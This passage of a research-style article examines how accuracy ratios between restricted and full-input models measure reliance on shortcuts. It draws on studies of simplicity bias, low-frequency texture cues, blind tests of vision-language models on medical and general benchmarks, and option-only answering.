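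For a network that scores 94.9%, the corrected ratio is 1.11 for the complex features and 1.00 for the simple one, yet the network uses only the simple one. Neither ratio is low in absolute terms, because a full model that follows a single cue should score about as well as a restricted model trained on that cue. So if the restricted model learned the cue properly, a low ratio rules out a full model that uses nothing else. But the full model may still use a cue that matters only together with others, or one that decides a small share of the examples, such as the actors' names that researchers planted in 1% of film reviews.

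Which cue wins can also depend on the size of the training set. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule p has a total cost of:

L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example caused by the rule's imperfect predictions. A shortcut with a short description wins when N is small. A more accurate but more complicated rule takes over once:

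N > (L_core − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_core)

If the rule based on the core feature takes 5,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.25 bits per example, it gives the shorter total description once there are more than 20,000 examples. Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on coloured digits switched features in the order this theory predicts.

Training on more data can also make a model rely on a shortcut. Some of the study's images had watermarks from a bank of random patterns, which were highly predictive but had to be memorised one by one. The theory predicts that networks will not use such a cue until the dataset is large enough to make memorising it worthwhile. A restricted model trained on a small sample might therefore fail to learn the watermarks, while the full model trained later on a larger dataset uses them.

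### Removing low frequencies from pictures of textures

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, report that networks also prefer less predictive cues in real images. They studied pictures in which fine texture should matter more than the shape of an object, including microscope images of tissue, fabrics and types of ground. They used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that arranges a picture's wave patterns in a grid, from the widest waves in the top left corner to the narrowest in the bottom right. Şirin and colleagues treated each diagonal of this grid as one frequency component and ran two tests:

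1. They trained a network on unaltered images, then removed one diagonal at a time from the test images. The loss of accuracy was that diagonal's contribution.
2. They removed a growing number of diagonals from both the training and the test images, starting with the lowest frequencies, and trained a new network each time.

The main network was a ResNet-50 trained from random weights for 200 epochs, with three seeds. A few low-frequency diagonals accounted for most of its accuracy on the texture datasets. But networks trained without some of those diagonals did up to 10% better.

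| Dataset | Classes | Contribution of the lowest diagonal | Accuracy with all frequencies | Accuracy after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP-Colorectal (tissue) | 14 | 24% | 84% | 88% |
| GTOS (ground) | 40 | 28% | 69.0% | 76.0% without one diagonal, 76.8% without four |

The GTOS accuracies are averages over six training settings. The result held in 10 of 12 combinations of four networks and three texture datasets. The exceptions were two vision transformers (networks that process an image as a set of patches) trained on fabric photographs. People wore the garments in these photographs, so the low frequencies also included bodies and backgrounds.

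The second test is a two-model comparison in which the restricted input is everything except the lowest frequencies. For GTOS without one diagonal, the raw ratio of restricted to full accuracy is 76.0 / 69.0, or 1.10. The full images contain all the information in the restricted images, so the full model failed to use some of the information available to it. Its accuracy was lower because it depended on the lowest frequencies.

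This is a problem for the ratio as a measure of reliance. A ratio of 1.10 for the remaining frequencies would suggest that a network trained on full images relies on fine texture, but the first test suggests that it relies mostly on the coarsest patterns. The ratio for those patterns could be low or high, depending on how many of them the restricted input keeps. Networks trained without most of the high frequencies did about as well as those trained on full images, so a wide band of low frequencies would have a ratio near 1. The lowest diagonal alone is just the picture's average colour, so a network trained on it would probably do badly at telling 40 types of ground apart, even though removing that diagonal from the test images did more damage than removing any other.

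Like other test-time ablations, the first test may overstate reliance, because a picture with its average colour set to zero is unlike anything in the training set. But two other results support the claim that low frequencies mattered. Light fog, which mostly changes low frequencies, lowered accuracy by up to 70%, while a slight blur, which mostly removes high frequencies, had little effect.

### Whether the low frequencies were a shortcut

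Şirin and colleagues say that a low-frequency shortcut exists when the contributions are concentrated in the low frequencies and removing those frequencies improves accuracy on ordinary test data. They describe this definition as broader than the usual one because it includes cues that harm performance on familiar data as well as on new kinds of data.

This definition is also broader because it applies whether or not the cue is part of the intended task. Grass is greener than gravel, so average colour could be a legitimate way to recognise the ground, but it still counts as a shortcut if the network relies on it too much.

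But the second condition excludes many ordinary shortcuts. Removing a hospital's metal token from chest X-rays would probably lower accuracy on scans from the same hospitals, so the token would not qualify. Şirin and colleagues' results on satellite images and pictures of galaxies are similar. The networks also depended heavily on low frequencies, and removing them improved average accuracy on corrupted images by up to 3–7%. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 1%, so Şirin and colleagues conclude that the low frequencies were not a shortcut on these datasets. The low frequencies could well be one under the definition used for the two-model comparison.

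The gain from removing low frequencies might also come from easier training. Low frequencies account for most of the variation in a typical picture. Şirin and colleagues rescaled each altered training set by its own mean and standard deviation, so removing the low frequencies made fine texture much stronger in the network's input. On GTOS, nearly all the gain came from removing the average colour, which also removes differences in overall lighting. The network might have benefited from stronger textures and more uniform lighting even if the low frequencies had not misled it about the label.

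Poor training settings are unlikely to explain the ResNet-50 results. On GTOS, removing between one and eight diagonals improved accuracy under all 12 combinations of optimiser and settings. Results for a small vision transformer were less consistent. With one of its six settings, accuracy fell from 60% to 35% when three diagonals were removed, and rose above 60% only when at least seven were removed.

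Training accuracy would help to separate the explanations. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, the networks classified at least 98% of the training examples correctly, although the simple feature alone gives only 95% accuracy. They had fitted the data well, partly by memorising exceptions, so incomplete training does not explain why they failed to learn the better features. If ResNet-50 also classified nearly all of its training images correctly before the removal, slow training would be a poor explanation for the gain.

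Another useful experiment would be to make the low frequencies ten times weaker instead of removing them, which would keep their information but stop them from dominating the input. If accuracy rose by as much as it did when they were removed, the problem would be their strength and not the information they carry. The two explanations overlap, because a feature's strength in the input is part of what Hermann and colleagues call its availability, and networks may rely on low frequencies because they are so strong. Under either explanation, the ratio of 1.10 shows that the full model's accuracy can be a poor estimate of how much useful information the full images contain.

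### What a low ratio establishes

A low ratio is evidence about one cue, one type of model and one way of training it. Suppose a ResNet-50 is trained for 200 epochs to tell cows from horses in 50,000 photographs with the animals hidden. It scores 53%, where chance is 50%, and the same type of network trained on the full photographs scores 90%. The corrected ratio is 0.08. With this training, the restricted model learned little from the backgrounds that helped it tell the animals apart. The full model can't be classifying by background alone, unless it learned a background cue that the restricted model failed to learn.

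That exception is less likely if the same network can learn a weak planted cue, such as a patch that indicates the right animal 60% of the time. Training on more photographs or with a stronger network would also help check for it.

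## Applying the comparison to large pretrained models

Outside researchers can't retrain GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Pro from scratch, and retraining such a model for every suspected cue would be far too expensive for OpenAI or Google. Researchers can instead test the finished model on inputs with part removed, but then both accuracies come from one model that has never trained on restricted inputs. They can also fine-tune a smaller pretrained model, continuing its training on restricted inputs, but this model has usually trained on different data from the full model. Either way, the accuracy ratio no longer compares two models with the same training history.

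### Removing the image from a finished model

Most of these tests use vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In a blind test, the model receives only the question, and its accuracy (blind accuracy) replaces A_r. Its accuracy when it also receives the image (sighted accuracy) replaces A_f.

A restricted model trained from scratch learns a dataset's cues from thousands of labelled examples. A large pretrained model has had no such training, so it may miss cues that it could easily have learned. It may also give correct answers that the dataset's text doesn't reveal, because it learned medicine from the internet or because its training data included the test questions. The blind score can therefore underestimate or overestimate how much the text reveals.

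It is also weak evidence of reliance, and *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Ordinary training examples include the right image, so the training loss doesn't depend on what the model does when the image is missing. Two models could behave identically with images, but without them one could guess and the other decline to answer.

Ahmed and colleagues also calculate how strongly training favours a model that uses the image over one that ignores it. The difference between the lowest average log losses that the two could reach is:

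L_text − L_full = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A once the question Q is known, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty once the image V is also known. If the questions nearly determine the answers, the difference between these two quantities is close to zero, and training provides little pressure to use the image. A model could then plausibly rely on the text, but the formula doesn't show which of the two models a real training run will produce.

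A missing image is also unlike most of what the model has seen, so in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) followed Gat and colleagues in giving each question an image from another question. They combined the answers of three models on 23 multiple-choice benchmarks. Even with the wrong image, accuracy was about 26 points above random guessing on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, and 11 points above it on MMMU, a set of college-level questions. They also swapped the questions while keeping the images. Many benchmarks designed to prevent answers from text alone had become easier to answer from the image alone, and only four of the 23 required both the text and the image.

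However, a swapped image can mislead a model. If a question asks for the colour of a car and the new photograph shows a red one, a model that uses images properly will answer "red", which will be wrong even if it could have guessed the right colour from the text.

### Four frontier models without images

In the *Mirage* study of March 2026, Asadi and colleagues used three medical and three general benchmarks to test four models released in 2025: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. For the blind tests, they removed the images but kept the prompts, so the models still received instructions to answer "based on the provided medical image".

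The models' mirage scores, which are raw ratios of blind to sighted accuracy, averaged 70–80% and tended to be higher on the medical benchmarks. The counts of correct blind answers that Asadi and colleagues give for three models and three benchmarks don't quite agree with their claim that blind accuracy was always more than half of sighted accuracy. The ratios in the table come from those counts. The corrected ratios assume that chance accuracy is 25% for MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU with four options per question, and 20% for MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions) and MicroVQA (questions about microscope images), whose options run from A to E.

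| Benchmark | Model | Blind | Sighted | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio | Sighted, on questions no model got right blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 | 41.1% |
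| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 | 23.2% |

Two of Gemini 3 Pro's raw ratios are below 0.5. The nine raw ratios average 0.63, lower than the published 70–80%, though the published averages also cover Claude Opus 4.5 and three more benchmarks. The models kept between a quarter and two thirds of their accuracy above chance, which is still a lot for questions meant to test vision.

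The last column comes from a cleaning method called B-Clean. Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without the image, then tested the models with images on the rest. This also works as a test of reliance. On MMMU-Pro, the models got 67–73% of the remaining questions right, so they were evidently using the images. On MicroVQA they got 15–23%, about what random guessing would give. They may have followed the same text cues with the image as without it, or the remaining questions may be unusually hard or have wrong answers in the key. GPT-5.1's raw ratios for the two benchmarks, 0.63 and 0.71, are much closer together than these accuracies.

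B-Clean also deletes good questions that a model happens to guess correctly. If three models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions. B-Clean removed 75% of MMMU-Pro. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to five models, most of them newer, and it flagged 61.0% of their multiple-choice questions. It would have flagged 69.9% if all five models had guessed at random.

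### How prompts, refusals and question formats affect the score

Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks without the images. Its accuracy was lower on all three when they added a sentence to the ordinary prompt saying that the image had been removed and asking for the model's best guess. Of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, the ordinary prompt gave better results in 23 and worse results in five.

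They suggest that a model told to guess becomes more cautious and stops using hidden patterns that it exploits when it assumes an image is present. This is possible, but they tested only one model and one wording. The added sentence also contradicted the rest of the prompt, which still mentioned an image, and that contradiction alone could have lowered accuracy. Whatever the cause, a blind test that asks for guesses can underestimate how much the text reveals about the answers.

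The prompts for all six benchmarks also named the dataset. Asadi and colleagues report that this significantly raised accuracy, which suggests that during training the models had learned patterns specific to particular benchmarks, or had learned some of the questions themselves.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that a model answering blind may either use patterns in the text or form an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They labelled a sighted answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. Simple classifiers partly predicted this label from two models' internal activity, with roughly 57–75% accuracy in one set of tests where guessing would give 50%. But a model that reads an X-ray correctly will also repeat its blind answer whenever the X-ray confirms it, so the label doesn't establish that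 the model ignored the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues leave a causal test of the two processes to later work.

Refusals are a bigger practical problem in newer models. Ahmed and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and two open models on 4,751 questions from ten datasets. GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 78.9% of the questions asked without the image, but also to 38.4% of those asked with it, so the tight limit on response length may be part of the cause. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of the five models answered correctly without the image. The image raised accuracy by about 1 to 77 points depending on the dataset, so no single ratio could describe all ten.

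The ratio can change greatly depending on how missing answers are scored. Suppose a model scores 80% on four-option questions with images. Without the images, it answers only 40% of the questions and gets half of those right. Counting the missing answers as wrong gives a blind accuracy of 20% and a raw ratio of 0.25. Leaving them out gives 50% and 0.63, and crediting them as random guesses gives 35% and 0.44. A report of a blind test should therefore include the share of questions the model declined to answer.

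Training can also lower the blind score without improving the dataset. Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, to decline when the image was blank or irrelevant. On blank images, the share of answers given as if the image supported them fell from 73.9% to 0.4%, averaged over four training runs. Accuracy with the right image was 47.0% before fine-tuning and 45.7–52.6% after, but the model also declined 14.8% of questions with valid images, up from 2.6%. The fine-tuned model's ratio would be close to 0, although the answers are still as easy to guess from the questions alone.

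Blind scores are much lower when models have no answer options to choose from. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) collected 540 images from existing benchmarks and had another language model mark free-form answers. On the original questions, six open models scored 40–69% with the image and 5–9% without it, which gives raw ratios of 0.10 to 0.15. This supports the conclusion that these models, without further training, couldn't answer the questions from text, but not the paper's broader conclusion that the questions can't be answered from text. Singla and colleagues didn't run the blind test on commercial models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their results don't contradict those of the *Mirage* study.

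### A text-only model trained on chest X-ray questions

Asadi and colleagues also trained a restricted model, which they call a super-guesser. They used ReXVQA, a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that can't process images, on 100,000 of the training questions and their answers, without the X-rays.

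On a held-out test set, the text-only model beat all the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, although the frontier models and radiologists could see the X-rays. It also wrote plausible explanations that referred to features of images it had never received. Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the result, because the base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA.

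This is closer to the original two-model comparison than a blind test of a finished model is. Asadi and colleagues trained the super-guesser on restricted examples from the dataset and tested it on new examples restricted in the same way. It could therefore learn which answers tend to be right for each kind of question, so its score measures sufficiency more directly. But it wasn't trained from scratch, so some of its accuracy may come from medical knowledge in the base model.

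The comparison lacks a full-input model that matches the super-guesser in size and training. The frontier models were much larger but, as far as the study shows, hadn't been fine-tuned on ReXVQA's questions, and the radiologists hadn't studied 100,000 of them either. The super-guesser's win shows that the questions contain strong cues, but not how much an X-ray would add for a model that had learned those cues. A better denominator would be the accuracy of a vision-language model of similar size, fine-tuned on the same 100,000 questions with their X-rays.

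### Training on the text of the test set

Many benchmarks for large models have no training set, and a separate training set may not share all the quirks of the test set. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should “Train on the Test Set”*, therefore propose that designers train a blind model on the test questions themselves before they release a benchmark. They use cross-validation, which keeps each question out of the training data of the model that answers it:

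1. Divide the test set into five parts.
2. Fine-tune a language model on the questions and answers in four of the parts, without the images.
3. Give it the questions in the fifth part, and record the probability it assigns to each correct answer. This is the question's bias score.
4. Repeat with each of the other parts held out in turn.

The share of held-out questions answered correctly estimates how well the text predicts answers across the whole benchmark. If an individual question has a high bias score, a model can probably answer it from the text alone.

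Brown and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. CV-Bench has questions about the number, position and distance of objects in images. VSI-Bench has questions about the size and layout of rooms in videos, and VideoMME has questions about many kinds of videos.

| Benchmark | Blind accuracy before fine-tuning | Blind accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 40.1% | 73.4% |
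| VSI-Bench | 25.0% | 56.4% |
| MMMU | 34.9% | 43.5% |
| VideoMME | 35.3% | 41.7% |

The first two benchmarks build their questions from templates, which leaves regular patterns for a model to learn. An ordinary blind test would have missed most of these patterns. On VSI-Bench, the model's score before fine-tuning was below the 34.0% that comes from always giving the most frequent answer, because a model can't exploit answer frequencies it has never seen. The scores after fine-tuning are lower bounds, since a stronger model might find more cues.

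The language model's bias scores don't show which cues it used. Brown and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and gave it hand-picked features of each question. For questions about an object's size, the random forest relied almost entirely on the average size of that kind of object. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench measured 90 cm on average, with a standard deviation of only 3 cm, so a model could give a good answer without using the video.

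They then used the random forest's scores to prune VSI-Bench. They repeatedly removed a small batch of questions, chosen mainly for their high scores, and recalculated the scores for the rest, because each removal changes the answer frequencies. This removed 937 of the 3,056 questions, or 31%. They tested LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that takes video and text, on the original and pruned versions. They also tested it after fine-tuning on 10,000 new questions made the same way as VSI-Bench's.

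| Test | Sighted | Blind | Gap in points | Raw ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions, no fine-tuning | 36.7% | 25.9% | 10.8 | 0.71 |
| Pruned questions, no fine-tuning | 31.3% | 20.3% | 11.0 | 0.65 |
| Original questions, fine-tuned | 57.1% | 44.7% | 12.4 | 0.78 |
| Pruned questions, fine-tuned | 48.7% | 32.0% | 16.6 | 0.66 |

For the fine-tuned model, pruning widened the gap between sighted and blind accuracy from 12.4 to 16.6 points. Pruning hardly changed the gap for the model without fine-tuning, probably because that model had not learned many of the cues. On the original questions, fine-tuning raised blind accuracy by 18.8 points and sighted accuracy by 20.4, so the model could have made most of its progress by learning patterns in the text. On the pruned questions, fine-tuning raised blind accuracy by 11.7 points and sighted accuracy by 17.4.

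Blind accuracy was bound to fall somewhat, because Brown and colleagues had removed questions that were easy for a blind classifier. The result is still informative because they used a different kind of model for the pruning. Even after pruning, the fine-tuned model kept about two thirds of its accuracy without the video, so many cues probably remained.

### Knowledge and inference as alternatives to shortcuts

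The main objection to blind tests is that a model may do well on them through knowledge or good reasoning. A student who sees only the options in a multiple-choice exam can sometimes rule out a false statement or work out what the question must have been. A large language model might be able to do the same, unlike a simple restricted model based on word counts.

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested this idea on four open models, including LLaMA-2 70B. After a few worked examples, the models received only the answer options from three benchmarks, without the questions. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model clearly beat the score from always choosing the most common answer position. The largest gap was 33 points.

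Balepur and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the test by showing them the questions with blank or identical options, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Accuracy barely exceeded the baseline, so simple memorisation was an unlikely explanation. They then had the models write a question to fit the options and answer it. On two benchmarks, this gave about the same accuracy as the options alone. Replacing the invented question with an unrelated one usually lowered accuracy, which suggests that the invented questions contained some useful information.

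In 42% of the 43 cases where LLaMA-2 wrote an answerable question and chose the right option, its question matched the meaning of the original. In the other 58%, the model reached the right answer through a different question, so inferring the original question could explain only part of its success.

Later models seem better at working out the question from the answer options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* covers 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that could write out their reasoning before answering. With only the options, GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. The researchers classified the strategies in 180 pieces of written reasoning from three of the models. Some used shallow cues, such as picking the "messiest" number, but more recalled facts, eliminated false options, compared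 the options or guessed the question. On ARC, guesses at the question matched the original in 83% of cases where the model answered correctly and 9% of cases where it answered incorrectly.

That contrast could also arise if a model picked an option because of a shallow cue and then wrote a question to suit it, since such a question would match the original more often when the option happened to be right. The written reasoning passed several checks, including one in which GPT-5 could predict a model's answer from it more than 90% of the time. That result shows only that the reasoning fits the answer, and a justification written afterwards would fit it too.

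Researchers can test a suspected cue directly by changing the answer options. In one example, the question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the bottle. If it had inferred the question from the options, it should have chosen the stove.

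Brown and colleagues count any pattern as a shortcut if it makes the image unnecessary in a test of vision, even if the pattern comes from general knowledge rather than an accident of sampling. For example, most refrigerators are 150 to 180 cm tall, so a model can estimate the height of one in a photograph without using the image. The knowledge is correct, but the question doesn't measure what its designers intended.

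This is convincing as a rule for designing benchmarks, but it doesn't show that knowing the usual height is a fault in a model. The same knowledge could help a model that also uses the photograph, for instance when part of the refrigerator is hidden. The accuracy ratio can't separate these cases, because correct blind answers raise it equally whether they come from knowledge, inference or a quirk of the dataset. A conflict test can help separate them. If a photograph clearly shows a refrigerator that reaches only to a person's knee and the model still answers 170 cm, it is relying on what it knows about refrigerators instead of the photograph.
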